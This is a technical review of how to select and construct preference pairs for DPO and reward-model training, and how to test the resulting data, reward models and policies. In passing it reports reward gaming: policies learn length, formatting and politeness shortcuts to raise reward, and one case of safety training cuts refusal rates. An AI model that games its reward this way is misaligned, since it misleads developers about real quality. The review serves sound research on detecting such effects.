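For 8-billion-parameter Llama models, training on the tenth of the pairs that BeeS selected beat training on all of them by 1.4 to 4.1 points of length-adjusted win rate. BeeS also helped when DPO sampled new responses in each round. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs per round raised the final win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for one policy and from 44.5% to 48.5% for another. Each new pair already consisted of the responses that one reward model scored highest and lowest, but a second reward model of similar accuracy often gave the two responses similar scores.

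### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues select from the other end of the scale, training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit gaps, which they calculate with a separate Llama 3 model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

| Dataset | Lowest-gap tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
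| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about a point on every dataset, although each difference alone is within the noise of an 805-question test. A random tenth of each dataset did almost as well as the full dataset, and better on Skywork, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the datasets are redundant than that hard pairs are especially useful.

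Qi and colleagues also report that Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' method, did no better than random selection. This comparison is unfair because Qi and colleagues kept only the easiest tenth of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half or more and found that training on only the easiest pairs works less well. Qi and colleagues also wrongly describe Selective DPO as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty.

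### Imitating the chosen response in a hard pair

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* keeps the hard pairs but trains the model to imitate the chosen response instead of comparing the two. It measures difficulty by the rating gap, which is never negative, so its hard pairs are those with similar ratings. On such pairs, DPO can lower the probability of both responses. Imitation avoids this by directly raising the probability of the chosen one.

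The resulting method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the easier pairs, in order of decreasing gap. It then trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses in the 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with the smallest gaps, about an eighth of the dataset. Compared with ordinary DPO, MixDPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B. But on Arena-Hard, a test built from difficult user questions, the Llama policy scored 16.6%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

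Imitation helped only when it was used for a small share of the pairs. When the developers used it for all pairs with a gap below 1.5 points, about half of the dataset, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%, no better than before preference training. In another test, they used imitation for the next-closest tenth of pairs and DPO for the closest tenth. The win rate was 8.7%, which suggests that the closest pairs in particular should be kept out of DPO, although the test changed two things at once.

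MixDPO also raised the length-adjusted win rate compared with discarding the hard pairs, but the raw win rate barely changed. The final imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency to make responses longer, and this may account for much of the stage's benefit. Imitating an equal number of randomly chosen good responses would show whether the hard pairs contribute anything beyond this length correction.

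### Moderate gaps between good responses

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate pairs most directly in *AIR*. They collected responses from 17 open models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate them from 0 to 9, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on 30,000 pairs at a time. Pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 gave the best average score over six benchmarks. The average was 1.3 points lower for pairs with a rating gap of 1, and 5.4 points lower for pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The results were similar with prompts from UltraFeedback and a different judge.

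The worse results from wide gaps could come from the gap itself or from the low quality of the rejected response. On this scale, a gap of at least 4 means the rejected response scores 5 or less, so the widest pairs also contain the poorest responses. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring response in a sample did more damage than the size of the gap.

The absolute quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 produced an average that was 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, choosing moderate gaps raised the average by 0.5 points, and requiring a high-scoring chosen response raised it by another 1.4.

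*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* found only a weak effect of absolute quality, but it tested this on pairs in which both responses had the same rating. A model can learn almost nothing from such pairs, however good the responses are.

He and colleagues also found that it helps to pair one on-policy response with one from another model, as long as neither source always supplies the chosen response. Training on this mixture gave an average score of 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the on-policy response was always the chosen one, and to 15.9 when it was always the rejected one. They suggest that the policy was learning to recognise the source instead of the better response.

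### Does "easy" mean the same thing in each study?

The gains in this table are changes in length-adjusted win rate relative to DPO on all the pairs, except those of He and colleagues, which are differences in benchmark average.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Policy | Best choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out loss | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after imitation training | Easiest half | 6.7 to 12.0 |
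| Deng and colleagues | Score gap and implicit gap combined | Llama-3-8B, base and instruction-tuned | Widest tenth | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Lowest tenth | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* | Rating gap | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B after imitation training | DPO on wider pairs, imitation on the closest | 2.5 to 5.1 |
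| He and colleagues | Rating gap | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Gaps of 2 or 3 points | 1.3 over narrower gaps, 5.4 over wider ones |

One study's "easy" pairs overlap with another's "intermediate" ones. About half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a rating gap below 1.5 points, so the easier half includes the gaps of 2 or 3 points that He and colleagues call moderate. The two rating scales aren't identical, but a developer who drops the half of UltraFeedback with the smallest gaps probably keeps many intermediate pairs. Geng and colleagues found that gains levelled off as the gap between two models widened, which is consistent with this.

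This doesn't explain the success of BeeS, which keeps only the tenth of pairs with the widest margins. The starting policy may explain more. Both studies that found a use for harder or intermediate pairs trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already learned from a large and varied collection of good responses. The clearest results in favor of easy pairs came from policies with much less training.

Deng and colleagues compared selecting pairs by the widest score gap with selecting them by how similar the two responses were on a measure of their connection to the prompt. For the base Llama model, the wide-gap pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate 2.7 points higher on UltraFeedback and 10 points higher on a version with responses from Llama-3-Instruct. For the instruction-tuned model, they were 1.9 points worse on UltraFeedback and equal on the other version. A policy that has already learned to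 avoid bad responses has less to gain from pairs that contain them. But BeeS also worked best for the instruction-tuned model, so a stronger policy doesn't always need close pairs.

### Wrong labels, model capacity and the choice of measure

Wrong labels explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues argue against this because performance didn't recover when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. But reversing every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. In a better test, they reversed only the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which raised the raw win rate by 0.6 and 0.4 points. These small gains suggest that wrong labels, at least those the reward model could detect, are a minor problem.

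The examples Gao and colleagues give suggest that some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excited child, full of giggling and bouncing. In one of the three hardest, the user asked whether one sentence follows from another, and a response in a similar voice is marked as chosen over a simple "Yes." In another, the user asked for punctuation, and the chosen response adds a travel article. Three examples can't show how common such errors are, but Gao and colleagues also describe the hardest pairs as likely mislabelled. Pairs of middling difficulty had correct labels and involved tasks that need more skill, such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

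Gao and colleagues prefer the explanation that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity, since larger models could use a greater share of the data. Deng and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback selected with BeeS, rather than on all of it, raised the length-adjusted win rate by 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.2 points for the 14B model.

However, capacity can't be the whole explanation. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the training loss fell as quickly on pairs with negative gaps as on pairs with positive gaps, and stayed high only on pairs with gaps near zero. The policy learned the negative-gap pairs easily, but learning them made it worse. Larger models may also rank pairs more accurately, which would concentrate the mislabelled pairs in a smaller share at the end of the ranking. The best cutoff would then move even if larger and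 smaller models could learn the same pairs.

The training objective also matters, since MixDPO benefits somewhat from pairs that harm DPO. But easy pairs have an advantage under other losses too. Deng and colleagues trained on the BeeS selection with three preference losses other than DPO's, and each time got better results than training on the full dataset.

Different measures of difficulty also select different pairs. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between score gaps and implicit gaps, and many pairs with strongly positive implicit gaps had strongly negative score gaps. Implicit gaps from a 1B and a 3B model agreed closely. When Gao and colleagues defined difficulty by held-out loss, the score gaps and rating gaps of easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* reports a clearer relationship between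 these measures, but MixDPO's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1% when it used score gaps instead of rating gaps.

One contradiction remains even with the same measure. Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth did slightly better than random pairs, though it probably includes many pairs with negative implicit gaps. Deng and colleagues' most negative pairs did far worse than random ones, on UltraFeedback as well as on the other datasets. Two differences between the studies might explain this, but that is a guess, because neither study tested the other's selection. Deng and colleagues selected more extreme pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback, and calculated the gaps with a model trained on that dataset, so a negative gap means that a pair contradicts the others in the dataset. In Qi and colleagues' study, it means that the pair contradicts preferences another model learned elsewhere.

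### Reward models

There is less evidence about reward models. Qi and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on the same selections and measured its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Lowest-gap tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

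The advantage over random pairs is larger here than for policies, at 1 to 4 points, but training on all the pairs still worked better for three of the four datasets. The close pairs helped most with close comparisons. Training on them instead of the full Skywork dataset raised accuracy on the hard chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Training on a random tenth lowered reasoning accuracy nearly as much, so most of that loss comes from having less data.

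Qi and colleagues also varied how much of SHP they used. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest gaps gave 62.8% accuracy, the lowest 10% gave 70.6%, and adding more pairs made little difference. Too little data is unlikely to fully explain the low accuracy at 5%, because SHP has 385,000 pairs and 5% is more than 19,000. The bottom of the ranking may contain many wrong labels, with useful hard pairs just above it. If so, a developer who wants hard pairs would do better to skip the most negative gaps, but testing this would require training on the second 5% alone.

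On a fifth dataset, Anthropic's human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, Qi and colleagues got 70.5% with the lowest-gap tenth, 68.0% with a random tenth and 71.1% with all pairs. The method tends to pick long responses, but length explains only part of its advantage. Training on the longest tenth of the Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, about a point more than a random tenth and three points less than the lowest-gap tenth.

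Accuracy on RewardBench is an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. He et al. labelled pairs with a reward model that scored 94.3 on the benchmark and with a prompted language model that scored 84.0. The policy trained on the language model's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average.

### Hard prompts

A pair can also be hard because the policy answers the prompt badly. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* compared the quarter of UltraFeedback prompts with the lowest average scores with an equal number of easier prompts. For each prompt, it paired the best and worst of five on-policy responses. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

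| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still improved every policy. Tülu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are the same size, so earlier training must have made Llama better at using hard prompts. Removing the hardest quarter from the full set slightly improved the Tülu and Mistral policies, and training Tülu on only the easiest 30% of prompts also helped. Improving the chosen responses for hard prompts, by sampling more or by using a 70-billion-parameter model, did not help.

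When He and colleagues selected prompts by how much the ratings of five models' responses varied, they got the best results from prompts with low variance. Guo and colleagues argue that DPO learns little from such prompts, but they measured variation among one policy's responses. When responses come from many models, high variance often means that at least one model failed badly, which produces the wide gaps that He and colleagues found harmful.

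### Training from easy to hard

A developer can train on hard pairs last instead of discarding them. This is a form of curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order of difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them from easiest to hardest, and that the policy got worse when the sorted run went on to the hard pairs. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* also found no benefit from ordering prompts from easy to hard. But *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* found that sorting pairs by rating gap improved DPO, even without the imitation stage.

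Li and colleagues report the largest benefit from ordering. They sort the pairs into a grid of nine cells, with three levels of prompt complexity and three levels of rating gap, and train on one cell at a time. Some routes through the grid cover every level of one dimension before moving up a level in the other, while others move diagonally so that both kinds of difficulty rise together. A self-paced version chooses the next cell based on how much the policy's held-out loss on that cell has just fallen.

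| Order | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Same stages, pairs assigned at random | 27.8% | 23.2% |
| Simple to complex prompts | 29.3% | 24.8% |
| Wide to narrow gaps | 32.1% | 27.5% |
| Best diagonal route | 35.1% | 30.5% |
| Self-paced | 35.6% | 30.8% |

These are average length-adjusted win rates over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.9 points. Ordering by prompt complexity alone had little effect, but combining it with ordering by gap raised the win rate by about another 3 points. Human raters preferred the diagonal route in 58% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and ordinary DPO in 27%. They preferred the diagonal route in 52% of comparisons with ordering by gap alone, and ordering by gap alone in 32%.

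Li and colleagues explain the gain by the variance of the DPO gradient, which they split into a part driven by prompt complexity and a part driven by the gap. The second part depends on how much the weight $1-p$ varies between pairs. At the start of training the weight is the same for every pair, so this explanation can only apply later.

The learning rate may be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues lower it along a cosine curve after a short warm-up. If the curve spans the whole of training, the last third of the pairs gets only about 6% of the total step size. Training on the hard pairs last then comes close to dropping them, which would reconcile the result with Gao and colleagues' finding that exclusion matters more than order. Training from hard to easy with the same schedule, or from easy to hard with a constant learning rate, would separate the effect of order from that of the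 falling learning rate.

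## What else the pair teaches, and how to test the result

A model trained on preference pairs learns any difference that helps it predict the label, whether or not the developer intended it. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 pairs. They then had it compare a policy's answers before and after DPO on such pairs in the same way. Differences that appeared more often in the pairs also appeared more often as changes in the policy's answers.

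In one of their comparisons, Gemma-2-9B wrote one response in each pair and Mistral-7B wrote the other. A reward model labelled one copy of the dataset and preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time. The other copy used constructed labels, which always marked Gemma's response as chosen. With the reward model's labels, 29% of the changes in a trained Llama 2 policy were improvements in a relevant quality such as truthfulness, compared with only 19% with the constructed labels. Across two policies and four measures of chat quality, training on the constructed labels made the policy worse than before in six of eight cases. Gemma also used more emojis than Mistral, and so did the policies trained to prefer Gemma.

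### Length and style

Length is probably the most common unwanted lesson that preference pairs teach. In Yang and colleagues' helpfulness experiment with training data generated by LLaMA-7B, the untrained model wrote an average of 79 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one). The policy trained on contrasting prompts wrote 118, and the policy trained with AI feedback wrote about 35.

With data from LLaMA-30B, the average lengths were 108 and 85, and human raters saw almost no difference in helpfulness. This fits the suspicion that length explained part of the earlier advantage. But longer answers aren't always preferred. On story outlines with 30B data, the policy trained on contrasting prompts averaged 139 tokens and the other policy averaged 89, yet GPT-4 preferred the shorter outlines 64% of the time.

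Style can be a shortcut too. Yang and colleagues removed many mentions of politeness from their harmlessness prompts because the policy quickly learned to raise its reward by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". *DynaCF* (2026) lists formatting, confident wording and stock phrases among other known shortcuts, and warns that training a policy against the reward model can amplify them.

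Even carefully built test sets contain such cues. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made one group of test questions by slightly rewriting prompts so that a model would give off-topic answers. They checked the method by hand, but not every example. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for features that predict the label. It reports that nine of the ten strongest features in this group were not about wording, and that most concerned length and formatting. A reward model might therefore do well on these questions partly by using such features instead of checking whether an answer fits the prompt.

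It is a warning sign if the chosen response is usually the longer one, as it was in 82% of Curci and colleagues' main pairs. A developer could discard pairs in which the longer response was chosen until they made up only half of the remaining data, but this would leave just 36% of the original pairs. ALMoST's length filter would not help, because it removes pairs in which the chosen response is too short.

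Another remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in length or style. The target probability for a tie is 50%, so if $x$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(x) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-x)$$

This is smallest at $x = 0$, so a model that rewards length has to stop doing so to fit the ties. Earlier methods add many ties, while *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks the ones that should most reduce the model's reliance on the unwanted feature. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) leave the pairs unchanged and train the reward model on internal features from which they have tried to separate out influences such as length.

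All these remedies can overcorrect. A longer answer is sometimes better because it covers more of the question, and a reward model that ignores length may score it too low.

### Traces of editing

Inserting an error into a good response can make a hard pair with a nearly certain label and two texts that match in length and style. But *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for images and text, warns against this method. It cites three earlier studies, not a test of its own, as evidence that reward models tend to learn the pattern that separates edited responses from originals, and then generalise poorly.

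For example, suppose a solution calculates 12 × 4 = 48 and then adds 10 to get 58. If an editor changes 48 to 46 but leaves the 58 alone, the solution contradicts itself. A model that miscalculated 12 × 4 as 46 would more likely have added 10 to get 56. A reward model could learn to spot the contradiction and still miss the ordinary mistake.

The Seed developers instead sampled several responses to questions with known answers. They ranked correct responses in the required format first, wrong ones in that format second, and wrong ones in any other format last.

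Others have used edited pairs anyway. For the version of Llama 3 that handles images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used a language model to change objects, attributes or calculations in good responses. It combined these pairs with human comparisons and with the model's own responses that a selection step had not chosen, so an edit was far from the only sign of a rejected response. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a model edits wrong calculations, swapped symbols and missing terms into its own correct solutions, then trains on the pairs with DPO. Traces of editing may matter less there, because the policy only has to make the wrong tokens less probable and doesn't have to judge answers from other sources.

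Realistic errors do not guarantee success. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studies a different kind of training, which uses artificial errors to teach models to correct their own. The researchers collected 100 solutions with real multiplication mistakes and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each. Nearly all the real mistakes appeared among the artificial ones, yet the models did not learn to correct themselves.

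Putting edited text on both sides can hide the trace of editing. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes pairs in which a model sometimes improves a poor tutoring response and sometimes damages a good one, so the edited response can be either the better or the worse one. A developer who only inserts errors could get a similar effect by having the same editor reword the chosen response without changing its content.

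### Hints that change the style

Giving a model the correct solution before it answers guides it strongly but also changes how it writes. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. In maths problems, seeing the solution changed the log probability of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by an average of 0.263, compared with only 0.083 for numbers and symbols. The copy that had seen the solution gave higher probability to shorter, more confident answers with less exploration, and policies trained on this signal wrote less and less.

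Their remedy is to give a second copy a wrong solution in exactly the same template. The signal for each token $y_t$ becomes

$$\log p(y_t \mid \text{correct solution}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{wrong solution})$$

Both hints make the model more confident, so contrasting them cancels much of the effect of style. Pan and colleagues average the second probability over four wrong solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.5% on maths competitions before training, 74.8% after training with the correct hint alone, and 78.4% after training with the contrast. Adding the contrast to two earlier methods gave smaller gains of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

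They did not build preference pairs, but the same problem should arise if the chosen response comes from a model that has seen the solution and the rejected one from a model that hasn't. A model trained on these pairs would then learn brevity and confidence along with correctness. Showing the second model a wrong solution in the same template would keep the two prompts matched, as RLCD does.

### Pairs unlike the policy's own responses

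A pair can have a correct label and no shortcut and still teach little, because the policy would never write either response. Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on pairs of its own responses, Gemma's, or Mistral's, with the same reward model choosing the best and worst of five responses. The policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.6% to 22.4% with its own responses, but only to 15.9% with Gemma's and 15.5% with Mistral's. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, did slightly better with Gemma's responses than with its own, 24.6% against 22.8%. Under that policy, the two responses in Gemma's pairs were closer in probability than those in its own pairs, which Huang and Goyal suggest as a possible explanation.

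A developer can detect a mismatch by comparing the per-token probability the policy assigns to the responses in the pairs with the probability it assigns to its own fresh samples. If the responses in the pairs are much less probable, the obvious remedy is to mix in some on-policy responses, as long as each source supplies both chosen and rejected responses.

### When both responses lose probability

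When DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, other responses become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, but they aren't always.

They showed this with one-word answers to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

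A small invented example shows how this can happen. Represent each word by two numbers, one for how affirmative it is and one for how mild. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). Each word's score then changes in proportion to the product of its vector with this direction:

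- "Yes" gains 3.
- "No" loses 1.
- "Never" loses 3.

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. What "No" and "Never" have in common cancelled out, and that was the negative meaning. (The example leaves out a second part of the update, which changes the word vectors themselves and favours "No".)

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the CHES score. Let $H_c$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H_r$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

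$$H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

and is higher when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from five levels of this score. The higher the score, the further the chosen responses fell in probability, and at the lowest scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

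This matters most for safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer unsafe prompts twice, and marked refusals as better than compliant answers. Because the model already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and a reward model picked the preferred one. The pairs were meant only to teach refusal, but DPO on them lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

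Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall, and so did keeping up to 15%. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by dropping pairs in which both responses refuse.

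Developers can watch for displacement by tracking the average log probability of the chosen responses during training. A fall is common and often harmless, so when they see one, they can sample from the policy and read the responses to see what has become more probable.

### Weighing the reward margin against the distance

Several of these failures involve pairs that differ in many ways, only some of them useful. Huang and Goyal propose a score that favours pairs with a lot of useful difference relative to the total, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

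$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the score gap from a reward model, and $\Delta e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. $\Delta p$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the policy before training.

Suppose one pair has a score gap of 0.04, 400 edits and a log probability difference of 100. Its DCRM is about 0.00002. A second pair with a gap of 0.03, 200 edits and a difference of 50 has a DCRM of about 0.00003. It ranks higher because its gap is only a quarter smaller, while its distance is half as large. The number of edits is always at least the difference in length, so DCRM also favours pairs of similar length.

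Their pairing method calculates DCRM for every pair of sampled responses and keeps the pair with the highest value. Five samples give ten pairs to compare, and the method needs no new responses. The table compares this method with the best-and-worst rule, using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Policy | Source of responses | Best and worst | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
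| Llama-2-7B-Chat | The policy | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | The policy | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Across many datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Some of that correlation may reflect the benefit of on-policy responses, which had the highest DCRM. The score gap was essential, because without it the method picked nearly identical responses and Llama 2's win rate fell to 14.8%. Leaving out the edit count raised Llama 2's win rate to 24.0% but lowered the score on Arena-Hard.

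DCRM ranks pairs higher when their responses are close together, while Razin and colleagues recommend responses that are clearly distinct. Both criteria would exclude a pair of similar refusals, because its score gap is close to zero. They might give different results for two long solutions that differ by one wrong number, since such a pair has few edits, a potentially large score gap and probably very similar internal states. Neither study tested the other's measure. DCRM would also rank deliberately edited pairs very highly, so it is safer to use on ordinary samples.

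### Testing the data

The first test is a blind audit. A developer draws pairs at random, hides how each response was produced, shuffles the order, and asks people which response is better. This uses human labels, but only to test the data and not to train on it. If the people agree with 150 of 200 labels, the estimated label accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 3.1\%$$

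and a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. By the earlier $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, a reward model would then need four times as many pairs as with perfect labels. The ends of the interval correspond to about seven times and 2.6 times. That is precise enough to decide whether the method works, but not to choose between two similar prompts. Halving the interval takes 800 pairs.

Some pairs should go to two people, because the estimate would be hard to interpret if the two often disagreed. Counting errors separately for each kind of prompt also helps, because errors concentrated in one kind do more harm than scattered ones.

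An audit can't detect shortcuts, because a label can be right even when length alone predicts it. The second test is to train a simple classifier on only the differences in length, bullet points, headings, bold text and emojis, then measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. High accuracy isn't proof of a problem, since good answers may be longer. But if, for example, the longer response is chosen in 80% of the dataset and people prefer it in only 60% of the audited pairs, the method used to build the pairs has added a length cue.

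A variation is to train a small language model on the two responses without the prompt. The model should do little better than chance on pairs like those in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, where the rejected response is a good answer to a different question.

Third, the developer can train small models on altered pairs. Reversing the labels should reverse the effect, as it did in Geng and colleagues' controls. Pairs in which both responses come from the same source, with labels assigned at random, should have almost no effect. If they improve the policy as much as the real pairs do, the labels aren't responsible for the gain. But a length shortcut would pass both checks, because reversing the labels also reverses the shortcut. A better check for a length shortcut is to train on a subset of pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in length.

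### Testing the reward model

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on human comparisons that it hasn't seen. The test set doesn't have to be large. In the study of AI tutors, the researchers trained on 11,346 synthetic pairs and tested on 414 human-ordered ones. Annotators compared 337 of the test pairs, and the researchers inferred the order of the rest, since if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The annotators' agreement on 57 shared pairs was 0.93.

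Yang and colleagues tested their reward models on 2,000 human comparisons for each task.

| Training data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Contrasting prompts, 7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| AI feedback, 30B | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| Contrasting prompts, 30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| AI feedback, 30B, with worked examples for the judge | 57.0% | – |

The harmlessness column poorly predicts how the policies behave. The 30B reward model trained on AI feedback agreed with people less often than chance, yet Yang and colleagues found that the policy trained with it avoided harmful replies reasonably well. A separate reward model, trained on human comparisons, scored that policy's responses 0.98 on average, compared with 0.26 for the untrained model's.

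Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt produced the most accurate reward model in the table, but the policy trained with it gave almost the same reply to very different messages. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, the policy replied that it was sorry and wasn't sure how it could help.

The separate reward model wasn't reliable either. It gave the 7B AI-feedback policy a score of 1.11, higher than the 30B policy's, although Yang and colleagues thought the 7B policy was fairly ineffective when they read its responses.

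Later work helps explain such disagreements. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger policies. According to Malik and colleagues, the paper finds that the spread of a reward model's scores matters as well as its accuracy. If a reward model ranks the policy's responses correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from. A developer can check the spread by scoring several responses to each prompt.

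Malik and colleagues also measured how well accuracy predicts usefulness. For most questions in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-n selection, in which each model picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy was a much rougher guide. Among 17 reward models used to train the same policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, low scorers tended to produce worse policies. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, raising the policy's benchmark average from 54.1 to around 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. Some of these had started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, which shares a base model with the Tülu policy but had different later training. Others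 had trained on different prompts from the ones used in reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out a bad reward model, but not for choosing the best of several decent ones.

Best-of-n selection is a good next test because it uses the policy's own responses and requires no further training. The developer samples perhaps 16 responses per prompt, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and checks it against known answers or human judgments. A random pick and the longest response are useful baselines. If the reward model barely beats the longest response, it has probably learned little beyond a preference for length. Repeating the test with more samples per prompt shows whether the picks keep improving or the reward model starts to select responses it overrates.

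Malik and colleagues offer another check, using questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push the policy toward an arbitrary choice.

### Testing the policy

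The final test is a blind comparison of the trained policy with the policy before training and with one trained on the best available alternative data. A model can do most of the judging, but it is least reliable when the policies are close in quality. In most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 60% to 80% of the time. For story outlines from the two 30B methods, agreement was only 59%, and the human raters and GPT-4 favoured different methods.

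Win rates should come with the average response length and a measure of repetition. In a sample of replies to the harmlessness prompts, 66% of three-word sequences were distinct for the 7B policy trained on contrasting prompts, compared with 95% for the untrained model, because the trained policy often refused in the same words. Many of those refusals were correct, so the win rate alone would not reveal the repetition.

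The developer should also test abilities and habits that the pairs were never meant to change, such as maths, refusal of unsafe requests and giving in to a user who objects. Huang and Goyal's method of listing the most prominent differences is useful here too, because applying it to 200 answers from before and after training can reveal side effects that nobody thought to measure.
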